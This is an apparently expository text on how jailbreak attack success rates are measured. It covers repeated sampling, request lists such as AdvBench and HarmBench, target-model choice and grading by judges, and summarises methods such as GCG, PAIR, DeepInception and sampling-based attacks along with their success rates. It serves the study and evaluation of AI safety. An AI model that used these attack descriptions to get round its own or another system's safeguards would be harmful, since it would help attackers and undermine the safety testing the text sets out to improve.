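Best of *K* suits an attacker who needs only one answer. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the all-of-*K* rule to test whether an attack works reliably. The names vary between papers. Chouldechova and colleagues call best of *K* "Top-1", but note that the paper introducing the GPTFuzzer jailbreak used "Top-1" for the best single template.

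The number of tries has a large effect under the best-of-*K* rule. Let *p* be the chance that one response to a request succeeds, and suppose the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *K* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>

If each try succeeds independently with probability *p* = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% with one try and 1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup>, or about 98%, with 392 tries, even though the attack is no better.

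### 89% against 31%

The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison by Huang and colleagues, who introduced a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation in 2023. It leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings a model uses to choose its words. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported an ASR of 89% for their method and 31% for GCG.

Generation Exploitation generated eight responses to each request under each of 49 settings, for a total of 392. A scoring model picked the most promising one, and the judge graded only that. GCG took 500 steps to tune the text it adds to a request, but then got only one response. So Generation Exploitation's 89% is close to the rate at which at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while GCG's 31% is the rate at which a single response succeeds.

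Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the comparison can't show which method is more effective. Generation Exploitation might still do better in a fair comparison. They suggest testing GCG on 392 of the 500 versions of its text and counting a request as a success if any of them works.

They also reran the Generation Exploitation experiment with 49 responses per request at every setting. On the 13B model, the one-shot ASR stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings made the wording more random. On the 7B model, the one-shot ASR rose more noticeably with temperature, so the settings themselves seem to have had some effect there.

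The best-of-49 rate could rise without the one-shot rate because randomness affected requests differently. It lowered the chance of success for many requests, but raised it from almost zero to a small chance for others. The average chance per try barely changed, but even a small chance often produces at least one success in 49 tries.

### Why the average is not enough

Two lists of 100 requests can have the same one-shot ASR and completely different best-of-50 rates:

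| List of 100 requests | One-shot | Best of 50 | All of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each request succeeds 20% of the time | 20% | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |
| 20 always succeed and 80 never do | 20% | 20% | 20% |

When requests differ in their chance of success *p*, the expected best-of-*K* rate is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup> over the requests. Putting the average *p* into the formula instead overestimates the rate, unless every request has the same *p* or *K* is 1. A one-shot ASR of 20% is compatible with any best-of-50 rate from 20% to nearly 100%.

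Estimating *p* separately for each request helps, but the predictions can still be wrong. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 tries at each of 159 requests and used the results to predict the best-of-1,000 rate. They tested 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge. When they put each request's observed success rate into the formula, the predictions were 12 percentage points too low on average, and never too high.

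The gap comes from requests that rarely succeed. A request with a 0.2% chance of success per try has an 82% chance of failing all of its first 100 tries, in which case the researcher records its *p* as zero. Over 1,000 tries, it has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. Feng and colleagues instead fitted a smooth curve to the spread of *p* across requests, which cut the average error to 1.7 points. The curve applies only to that combination of requests, attack, target model and judge.

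This assumes that tries are independent, and often they aren't. Fifty near-copies of a prompt may all fail for the same reason, while an adaptive attack bases each new try on earlier failures. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety testing, therefore warns against treating a curve of success by number of tries as a property of the model alone. The curve also depends on how the attacker generates the tries and who judges them.

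### When the budget changes the winner

Allowing more attempts can change which attack looks stronger. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini: ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write jailbreak text, and a crude method that randomly alters letters in the request. ADV-LLM did better with one attempt, but the crude method had overtaken it by 15 attempts. With 1,000 attempts, the crude method had a success rate of 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

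The ranking of target models can also depend on how many responses are counted per request. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) ran GCG on 100 requests against two small models. With one response counted per request, GCG succeeded 20% of the time against Gemma 3 1B and 37% against Llama 3.1 8B, so Gemma looked safer. With the attacker's best of 50 responses counted, the rates were 87% and 79%. That eight-point gap is small for 100 requests, but Gemma no longer looked safer.

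*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on Vicuna-7B. DeepInception wraps a request in a fictional story, while rewriting rephrases the request over several rounds. Changing how many attempts each attack was allowed reversed their ranking.

| Attack | Original set-up | ASR | Revised set-up | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | One response | 32% | Five responses | 66% |
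| Rewriting | Five searches of up to five rounds each | 64% | One search of up to five rounds | 16% |

Rewriting went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind. But the revised set-up cut both its number of separate searches, from five to one, and its number of responses, from up to 25 to up to five, so the experiment can't show how much each change mattered. If each search had a 16% chance of success, at least one of five independent searches would succeed 58% of the time. That is close to the original 64%, so running four fewer searches could explain most of the fall in rewriting's success rate.

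The attacks still didn't use equal amounts of compute in the revised set-up, because rewriting also calls a model to rephrase requests and check for refusals. Nguyen and colleagues used only 50 requests, did not repeat the full experiment, and don't claim statistical significance. The differences are large enough to show that the published ranking of two attacks can depend on the set-up, but they don't show which attack is better.

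### Repeating the request without an attack

If extra tries alone raise the ASR, a new jailbreak should have to beat repeating the original request. The resampling baseline sends the unaltered request as many times as the jailbreak is allowed to try, and counts successes by the same rule. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) already used this kind of baseline, giving unaltered questions 25 tries each when comparing them with a set of 24 handwritten jailbreak prompts.

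Many papers try the unaltered request only once. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models, using 160 requests. On Llama 2 7B, the unaltered requests had an ASR of 31%, and the best jailbreak had an ASR of 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent each unaltered request to the same model 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, which makes the responses very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success.

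That nearly matches the best jailbreak, but the two figures come from different judges. Some of the 160 requests are harmless, which makes success easier with or without a jailbreak. The details of the rerun are also unclear, because the paper's main text describes the 7B model and 50 samples, while its appendix describes the 13B model and 49 samples.

Comparing methods within Chu and colleagues' own results avoids the problem of different judges. One of their 17 methods, Generation Exploitation, was close to a resampling baseline. Their version sent the unaltered request with 50 different settings and counted the attack as successful if any attempt worked. It scored 72% on Llama 2 7B, higher than 15 of the other 16 jailbreaks. Those jailbreaks got one response for each candidate prompt, although the ones that revise their prompts could do so up to 50 times. On Llama 3 8B, however, Generation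 Exploitation scored 50% and the best jailbreak 88%, so repetition doesn't explain all of the jailbreaks' success.

Beyer and colleagues also found that a good attack can succeed more often than repeating the plain request. On Llama 3.1 8B, sending the plain request 50 times gave an ASR of 46%, and sending it 1,000 times gave 65%. A version of GCG reached 84% with 50 responses, but it needed far more computation. Each GCG step takes about as much computation as generating 92 responses, so the attack's 250 steps were equivalent to about 23,000 responses.

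Beyer and colleagues tested whether five attacks found more effective prompts in later steps of their search than in the first. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, did so consistently. A paper that counts a success at any step could therefore credit the search method with successes that came from repeated tries.

They also found that plain repetition on Llama 3.1 8B worked best at a temperature of about 1.0. At higher temperatures the text became incoherent and the ASR fell sharply. This is a reason to be cautious about the 83% at temperature 2.0, though that figure comes from a different model and judge.

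Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times at temperature 0.8, the default in the software they used. In their main test, with one response per request, none had succeeded. With 100 responses per request, at least one was counted as a success for 100%, 80% or 50% of the requests, depending on the judge. In an informal manual check, the figure was about 42%.

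Repetition also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed responses, and its errors are independent, it will pass at least one of 100 failures 63% of the time. The 100% figure came from a rule that only checks for refusal phrases, and some of the responses were incoherent. The 42% is more believable, but it rests on one author's subjective judgement, one run and an old, small model. Even so, it is good evidence that the model may comply with a request it has already refused.

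### One attack with many settings

Most jailbreaks have settings, such as the choice of template or the number of rounds, and papers often report the ASR for the best combination. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) argues that researchers should publish the ASR for every combination they test, along with two summary figures.

The Variant Sensitivity Measure is the gap between the best and the average ASR across combinations, divided by the best. It is 0 if every combination does equally well and close to 1 if only one works. Union Coverage is the share of requests that succeed with at least one combination. Maple and colleagues calculated both measures for two attacks, using 100 requests. They tested nine combinations for PAIR, in which one language model revises prompts for another, and 36 for bijection learning, which puts the request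 into a made-up code.

| Attack and target model | Best ASR | Average ASR | Variant Sensitivity Measure | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

An ASR of 81% doesn't describe bijection learning in general, but the average depends on which settings the researchers include. On Mistral-7B, 15 of the 36 combinations never succeeded, and an attacker who knew that would not use them. Maple and colleagues accept that the best ASR is the right summary of the strongest single combination. That ASR is probably a little too high, because they chose the combination using the same 100 requests on which they report its ASR.

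Union Coverage has the same problem as the comparison of 89% with 31%, because trying 36 combinations takes 36 tries. Maple and colleagues don't report the success rate for 36 tries with the best combination alone. They say that PAIR's three templates complement each other, because together they reached 88% on Mistral-7B, while the best one alone reached 69%. But the separate rates were 53%, 55% and 69%, and if the templates had succeeded independently of one another, their combined rate would have been 93%. The extra tries could therefore explain the whole gain. Union Coverage is still useful to a defender who wants to know which requests are vulnerable, provided the paper states how many tries it took.

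### Reporting success at every budget

*Fair ASR* (2026) gives every attack the same maximum number of calls to the target model and reports the ASR after each call. Readers can then see if one attack overtakes another at, say, 15 calls. The curve for an attack with only ten prepared prompts goes flat after the tenth. *EvalSafetyGap* adds that researchers should choose the budgets before the test, so that they can't pick the point where their own method looks best.

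Counting only calls to the target model leaves out the computation that GCG uses to tune its text and the calls that PAIR makes to a second model. Beyer and colleagues therefore compared attacks at equal computation as well as at equal numbers of responses.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) combines success and effort in a single score by counting a success for less the more extra queries it took. The score is convenient for ranking attacks, but it can hide differences that matter to an operator. Depending on how heavily extra queries are discounted, an attack that succeeds on 40% of requests at the first try and never improves could score the same as one that succeeds on 80% but needs dozens of tries. An operator who bans users after three refused requests should worry more about the 40% attack. If the model's weights are public, nobody can ban the attacker, so the 80% attack is the greater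 threat.

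## How papers choose prompts and target models

Two teams can use the same attack, attempt budget and success rule and still report very different attack success rates (ASRs) if they pick different requests or target models. In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran the PAIR attack against five open models, using 100 harmful requests from each of two lists, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. PAIR's average ASR was 58.8% on AdvBench and 78.8% on MaliciousInstruct. That 20-point gap is larger than the 11.8 points by which the paper's new attack beat its closest rival on AdvBench.

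### AdvBench

AdvBench came out in 2023 alongside GCG. Its main list has 520 harmful requests, written as short instructions in English. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) called it the "de facto standard" and chose it because other jailbreak studies had used it or something very similar. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) reports that AdvBench, HarmBench and the main lists derived from them have been cited by over 5,700 papers between them.

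Many requests in AdvBench are near-duplicates. Golchin and Wetter scored how similar each request was to every other and found that over 45% of requests had a near-identical match at a similarity of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally long list of school maths problems. *HarmBench* (2024) combined automatic comparison with manual checks and counted 58 distinct behaviours in AdvBench.

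Repeating requests makes a result look more precise than it is. If an attack succeeds on half of 520 unrelated requests, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points either way. If the 520 consist of 58 distinct requests repeated equally often, and copies always have the same outcome, the margin is about 13 points.

Near-copies in AdvBench can also spoil the separation between training and testing. *Jailbreak Mimicry* used 320 AdvBench requests to help train a model that writes jailbreaks, then tested it on the other 200. If the split was random, a test request with exactly one near-copy in AdvBench had a 62% chance of having that copy among the 320 used for training.

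Some requests are too vague to judge. *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring* (2024) gives the example of a request that asks for a program to exploit weaknesses in internet-connected devices but doesn't name a device. Other requests, such as some about drugs, concern things that are illegal only in some countries.

Golchin and Wetter mainly object that the requests are too blatant. Phrases such as "without getting caught" reveal the user's intentions, so a model can refuse by recognising the wording. They rewrote the requests to remove such language while keeping the purpose, and the average ASR across ten models rose from 3.86% to 87.54%. But the rewriting also moved real people and institutions into invented settings, which is itself a jailbreaking technique, and the paper presents it as one. The increase shows that the original wording makes refusal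 easy, but it is weaker evidence of how real attackers write. Golchin and Wetter both work at Labelbox, a company that sells data to AI developers.

### Fifty requests at a time

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), which introduced PAIR, ran one of its comparisons on only 50 AdvBench requests because the full list had many duplicates. *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks* (2024) also used 50, explicitly following earlier papers. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* and *For Research Purpose Only*, both from late 2026, still used 50.

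Using fewer requests saves money, and dropping duplicates is sensible, but papers don't all drop the same requests. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found papers that used 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests from longer lists, often with little or no explanation of how the requests were chosen. A fair comparison then requires rerunning every baseline on the new subset, which raises the total cost to the field.

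HarmBench has the same problem. Its text list has 400 requests, of which 100 ask for copyrighted material. Attacks succeed much less often on those 100, so leaving them out tends to raise the ASR. *For Research Purpose Only* ran its main tests on 80 HarmBench requests, then repeated them on all 400, where its attack had an ASR of 75% on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 86% on Qwen2.5-7B. Few readers could tell from the name "HarmBench" alone which list a paper used.

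### Requests that are not harmful

AdvBench requests are so blatant that models usually refuse them. A list can also have the opposite fault and include many requests that models answer without a jailbreak. To compare 17 jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories based on the usage policies of large AI companies. When they first sent each request once with no jailbreak, between 31% (on Llama 2 7B) and 52% (on Vicuna-7B) counted as successes. In some categories, such as adult content, the rate reached 80% to 94%.

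Either the models were very unsafe or the requests weren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how subscriptions to adult websites work.

They then compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time. It prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at particular groups. Complying with one of the ten would clearly have broken the policy. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable.

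Most of the ten prompts asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden, so a truthful "yes" might count as a successful attack. Several left out details the model would need. When one asked for help producing social media posts for a campaign, Llama 3 asked for more information. Llama 3 refused the one request that was clearly a violation. Chu and colleagues had nevertheless reported that political activities, which OpenAI banned, had the highest jailbreak success rate of any category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at over 80%.

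The close reading covers only ten of the 160 requests, and some borderline ones would become violations if the model actually wrote the material. So nobody can say how much of the 31% to 52% came from harmless requests. But the effect on a comparison is easy to work out. Suppose a share *h* of the list is harmless and the model always answers those requests. If an attack succeeds on a share *a* of the harmful ones, then

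reported ASR = *h* + (1 − *h*) × *a*

With *h* at 30%, an attack that succeeds on 20% of the harmful requests gets a reported ASR of 44%, and one that succeeds on 60% gets 72%. The weaker attack's score more than doubles, and the gap between the two attacks shrinks from 40 points to 28. A model that refuses harmless questions would also look safer, although those refusals only make it less useful.

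Comparing a model's results across categories is risky even when every request is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that nobody has matched the categories for difficulty, so a model may face an easier test on adult content than on hate speech.

Lists also go out of date. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sent models the unaltered requests from JailbreakBench, another public list. Many succeeded on older models and a few on newer ones, possibly because companies had changed their rules about what models may answer.

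*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) checked that each of its 313 requests was distinct, answerable and easy to grade, and that the major companies' latest models refused it. The refusal check removes most harmless requests, but it also removes any harmful request that one of those models already answers, so a list built this way will miss some of the worst gaps in a model's training.

### Why papers attack the models they do

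White-box attacks need a model with public weights, which rules out most leading commercial systems. Small open models also take less compute to run, which matters for a search as compute-intensive as GCG. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) excluded models that repeatedly timed out or failed to respond, and its results table covers five models with one to three billion parameters. Even these timed out on 18 to 31 of the 73 prompts. Gemma 3 1B, one of the five, was vulnerable to 49 prompts, which is 67% of all 73 but 92% of the 53 it processed.

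Researchers keep using old models so that they can compare their results with earlier work. *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (2025) chose Vicuna-7B, Llama 2 and Llama 3 because they were "highly influential". Reusing labelled data also keeps old models in use. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) tested judges on two collections of responses that people had already graded. One collection came from Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The other, from *JailMeter*, contained only responses from GPT-4o mini.

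Attacks on easy targets produce impressive headline results. *Making Them Ask and Answer* (2024) noted that Vicuna "lacks safety alignment" but still attacked it, and reported a 100% success rate. It is hard to show that researchers choose a target because it is easy, since an earlier paper has nearly always used the same one.

Easy targets also make it hard to compare attacks. In GCG's first tests, GCG and an older method each found a single piece of text to add to 100 new requests. Both had an ASR of 98% on Vicuna-7B, but on Llama 2 7B, GCG had 84% and the older method 35%. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness* did its detailed analysis on Llama 2 13B because that model's ASR was only 14% under ordinary conditions, which left room to measure an increase. Several other models were already above 80%.

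Older models aren't always easier to attack, though. In *Making Them Ask and Answer*, the attack succeeded on 64.2% of requests against Llama 2 13B and about 90% against GPT-4. More seriously, a result on one model may not hold for another. Tan and colleagues' new attack had an average ASR of 84.4% on AdvBench against the five open models, but only 19% against Claude Haiku 5.5, a small commercial model. The 89.8% in the paper's abstract is an average over the open models only. On Haiku, the new attack beat its closest rival by four requests out of 100, which could easily be chance.

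### What papers from 2026 used

| Paper | Requests or prompts | Targets include |
|---|---|---|
| *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (February) | 73 jailbreak prompts from forums, papers and elsewhere | Open models with 1 to 3 billion parameters |
| *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness* (August) | Mainly 50 from AdvBench | Seven open models, chiefly Llama 2 13B |
| *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (September) | 260 questions from two public lists, in one of its collections | Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 |
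| Tan and colleagues (October) | 100 from AdvBench, 100 from MaliciousInstruct | Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and three small commercial models |
| *For Research Purpose Only* (November) | 50 from AdvBench, 80 from HarmBench | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen2.5-7B |

Llama 2, a model from 2023, appears in two of these five papers. Nguyen and colleagues also used it in 2026, along with Vicuna-7B. Other work from the same year, including the tests by FAR.AI and Anthropic, attacked leading commercial models. Five papers are too few to show what share of the field still relies on old or small models, and there doesn't appear to be a published count.

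The closest available evidence is a study of how well papers identify their models. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed all 72 papers centred on language models that eight leading security and software engineering conferences published in 2023 and 2024. Only about half concerned the security or safety of the models themselves. The rest used models for tasks such as finding bugs. Two reviewers read each paper and found that 33 of the 72 had at least partly generalised their findings to other models without enough evidence. They judged that one more probably had.

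### One name, several models

The most common fault among the papers in that review was vagueness about which model they had used. Of the 72 papers, 53 (74%) gave too little detail to identify the exact model, and another nine had the problem in part. None discussed the problem.

A commercial name such as "GPT-4" covers several dated versions, or snapshots, and the company can change which one customers get. To measure the effect, Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret key and made 1,000 attempts to extract it, using 16 kinds of attack. One snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the key in 4.6% of attempts and the next in 16.1%. The three GPT-4o snapshots leaked it in 0.1% to 1% of attempts. The experiment tested only whether models kept a secret, so it doesn't show how much results for harmful requests would vary between snapshots.

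Open models come in variants too. People often download a quantized copy, whose weights are rounded to save memory. With 4-bit rounding, one supplier's copy of CodeLlama 7B leaked the key in 15% of attempts and another's in 58%. Without rounding, both suppliers' copies leaked it in about 19%.

If a replication fails, vague model names make it impossible to tell whether the first result was wrong or the model has changed. Attack researchers often make a change more likely by warning the company before publishing. Exact identifiers also expose simple mistakes. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) lists GPT-4.1-mini twice in its table of versions, and the identifier beside one of the entries belongs to GPT-4.1-nano.

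Even with the right model, the settings can change the result. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues ran GCG on 100 HarmBench requests against Llama 3.1 8B and varied one detail at a time. The chat template in the table is the fixed markup that software puts around each message.

| Change from the reference set-up | ASR |
|---|---|
| None (chat template recommended by Meta, the model's developer) | 77% |
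| Default chat template from a popular software library | 85% |
| Looser check for attack text that no user could enter | 78% |
| Unusual characters allowed | 73% |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues say that rounding lowered the attack success rate by 14 points, but they compare 71% with the 85% from a different template. The drop is six points against the matching set-up. With only 100 requests, most of these gaps could be due to chance, though not the 30-point fall without a system prompt.

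Most safety tests also use greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next word, while real chatbots pick partly at random. Even greedy decoding may not make a test repeatable. Chouldechova and colleagues found that an equivalent setting sometimes gave different text for the same request, possibly because they had split the model across several processors and stored its numbers less precisely.

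### Where errors enter a test

The 2025 position paper *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines three stages of a safety test: choosing requests, running the attack and evaluating the responses. Its first author, Tim Beyer, also led the study of repeated sampling described earlier.

The main complaint about requests is that papers test too few to support their claims. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 42% to 58%. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues reexamined an OpenAI paper which reported that the company's o1 model refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than other leading models. They estimated from a published graph that o1 correctly refused 274 of 313 harmful requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 247, a clear difference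 (*p* ≈ 0.004). They also estimated that o1 correctly answered 232 of 250 harmless requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 222, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.12).

They still accept OpenAI's conclusion because the company had larger private tests. Their calculation also treats the two models' results as independent, although both models were given the same requests. Comparing the results request by request might have shown a clearer difference, but that can't be done from a graph of totals.

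Small errors in attack code can make a model look more robust than it is. Llama 2 starts every reply with an invisible space. GCG searches for text that makes the model begin its reply in a particular way, and if the researcher's code leaves out the space, part of the search goes into suppressing it. This mistake doesn't show in the visible text, but it lowered GCG's attack success rate against Llama 2 7B from 91% to 63%.

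At the last stage, two popular judges were compared on more than five million responses. The attack success rates they gave differed by up to 25 points for some attacks and 24 points for some models, so changing the judge can change a ranking.

Their recommendations follow the same order:

- New lists should come with a small fixed subset for trial runs, and authors should use the full list for their main claims. Training and test requests should be separate, and creators should regularly release new requests that developers haven't seen.
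- Authors should document details such as the chat template and rounding, and compare attacks at equal effort or equal success rates.
- Authors should use several judges, check about 100 responses by hand, and sample responses as a real chatbot would. Defence papers should also report how often the model refuses harmless requests.

The paper includes a defence of current practice, which is that strong attacks on language models are expensive, longer lists of requests would shut out researchers with small budgets, and 50 requests are enough when an effect is large. The last argument is right for some claims. If an attack succeeds on all 50 requests in a random sample, its true success rate is probably above 94%. But a sample of 50 doesn't help much with ranking two attacks that score 60% and 70%.

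Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues also cite evidence that 100 carefully selected questions can predict a model's score on a general knowledge test of more than 15,000. The prediction depends on this selection, so a paper that uses 50 AdvBench requests because earlier papers did has no similar assurance that its results would hold on a larger set.

They add that other fields have advanced with flawed measures. Image generators, for example, improved quickly even though researchers criticised the standard scores for not matching human perception. But people can see that a generated picture is better, which they can't do with a jailbreak defence.

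## How judges decide whether an attack succeeded

Two judges can label the same responses very differently. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) used two judge models to score 12 million responses from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. The classifier released with HarmBench labelled 0.3% of them unsafe, while a judge called Granite labelled 4.4% unsafe, about 15 times as many.

### People, phrase lists, classifiers and prompted models

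*JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed about 90 jailbreak papers released between May 2023 and April 2024 and found four main kinds of judge.

| Judge | What it takes in | Where it errs |
|---|---|---|
| People | The request, the response and labelling rules | They disagree about partial answers and sometimes misread a response |
| List of refusal phrases | The response only | It passes gibberish and off-topic replies, and fails useful answers that contain a listed phrase |
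| Trained classifier | The response, and often the request | It can fail on responses unlike its training data |
| Prompted language model | The request, the response and grading instructions | Its verdicts change with the instructions and the model, and a response's tone can mislead it |

Human labels are the closest thing to a ground truth, so researchers test the other judges against them. But human labelling is slow and expensive. One team in the review paid its labellers $27.50 an hour.

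A phrase list counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of the listed refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The list in the GCG paper left out "not legal" and "not ethical", so a refusal in those words could count as a successful attack. Some later lists added "illegal", so a complete answer containing that word counts as a failed attack. Ran and colleagues tried the GCG list on 50 attack attempts that people had labelled, 31 of them as successes. It classified 32 of the 50 correctly, one more than labelling every attempt a success would have.

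Phrase lists also did poorly in two other checks. *JailbreakBench* (2024) tested possible judges on 200 prompts and responses, and phrase matching agreed with people only 56% of the time. For *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, three experts labelled 100 responses and counted 62 as failures. A phrase list wrongly counted 33 of those 62 as successes, while GPT-4 with written instructions made that mistake on three.

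Some trained classifiers are general moderation services, which look for hateful or violent language rather than checking whether the response answers the request, so they can miss dangerous instructions in neutral wording. In the 50 attempts that Ran and colleagues used, OpenAI's moderation service found only nine of the 31 successes. HarmBench's classifier is a version of Llama 2 13B trained to judge whether attacks succeeded, and it checks the response against a description of the harmful behaviour.

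Researchers can prompt a language model to apply any definition of success, but each team tends to write its own. Some models refuse to grade harmful text, as Llama 3 8B often did in the tests for *JailbreakBench*. An update to a commercial model also changes the judge, even if the instructions stay the same.

Human labelling was common in the earliest papers in the review, but closed commercial models and phrase lists, both cheaper, overtook it. Commercial models were prompted as judges in 37 papers, while 25 used phrase lists and 22 used people; some papers used more than one method. Commercial models became the most common judges in 2024. Phrase lists remained popular because they cost almost nothing and because authors wanted to compare their results with those of earlier attacks.

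Researchers still use lists of phrases to judge whether an attack succeeded. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) applied a list of 30 phrases to about 215,000 responses as its main measure. It also reports results from a language-model judge, so readers can at least check whether the conclusions depend on the choice of judge.

### Scoring whether an answer is useful

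*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* changed the test of a successful attack from whether the model refused to whether it helped the attacker. An earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for an attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic. When the StrongREJECT team tried to reproduce this, the model did not refuse, but most of its responses were empty or incoherent and would have taught an attacker nothing.

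The StrongREJECT judge is a language model that answers three questions about each response: whether it refuses, how specific it is, and how convincing it is. The last two get ratings from 1 to 5, which the software rescales to run from 0 to 1. The score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. If a response gets 4 for specificity and 2 for being convincing, the rescaled ratings are 0.75 and 0.25 and the score is 0.5. A response with the lowest rating on both counts scores 0, the same as a refusal.

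StrongREJECT compared nine automated judges, including two versions of its own, with human raters. Five paid labellers rated 1,361 responses to 17 jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching scored responses 0.48 higher than people did on average, and the prompted StrongREJECT judge scored them 0.01 higher. Phrase matching also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order, with a correlation of −0.39 between its ranking and the human one. The prompted StrongREJECT judge had a correlation of 0.85, slightly above the 0.82 of the best alternative, HarmBench's classifier.

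Usefulness is a sensible standard for requests that seek instructions. It fits other harms less well, since a threatening letter can do damage without teaching anyone anything. A judge that rates how convincing an answer sounds may also reward made-up answers that sound confident, even on StrongREJECT, whose prompts cover information that a person could check online.

### From judge errors to a wrong success rate

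Two rates determine how far a judge distorts an attack success rate (ASR). The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it marks as successes.

Suppose the model gives one response to each request, and a share *a* of the responses are real successes. The judge correctly marks TPR × *a* of all responses as successes. The other 1 − *a* are failures, and the judge wrongly marks FPR × (1 − *a*) of all responses as successes. Adding the two gives

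expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two equally vulnerable models and still make one look safer. In their example, the true attack success rate is 50% on both models, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
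| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 0.38 + 0.08 = 46% | 0.45 + 0.15 = 60% |

The judge misses more successful attacks on model A and wrongly counts more failed attacks as successes on model B. If a paper reported only the judge's accuracy, readers couldn't tell that the judge's errors caused the entire 14-point gap.

Judges' error rates differ between the models being tested. Claude 2.1 had a style of safe response that two judges often misclassified as compliance, though they rarely made this error with other models. The attack can also affect a judge's accuracy. Strings of nonsense characters may cause a model to ramble, and some judges count rambling replies as successes.

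If a researcher knows both error rates, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

*a* = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

The correction gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5 for model A and (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5 for model B. It needs error rates measured on responses like the ones in the study, so a researcher comparing two models should have people label a sample from each. It also works poorly with a weak judge. If TPR is 0.6 and FPR is 0.5, the divisor is 0.1, so a chance shift of two percentage points in the measured ASR moves the estimate by 20 points.

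The formula applies to single responses. When an attack makes many tries, false alarms accumulate, so the error rates have to cover the whole procedure.

### One attack at 96.0% and 2.7%

The main experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows how much a ranking of attacks can depend on the judge. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 AdvBench requests, which made 150 cases per attack. They evaluated the results with a phrase list, with the classifier from the Generation Exploitation paper, and with Qwen3-30B, a language model, following StrongREJECT's instructions. These are the average attack success rates across the three models:

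| Attack | Phrase list | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
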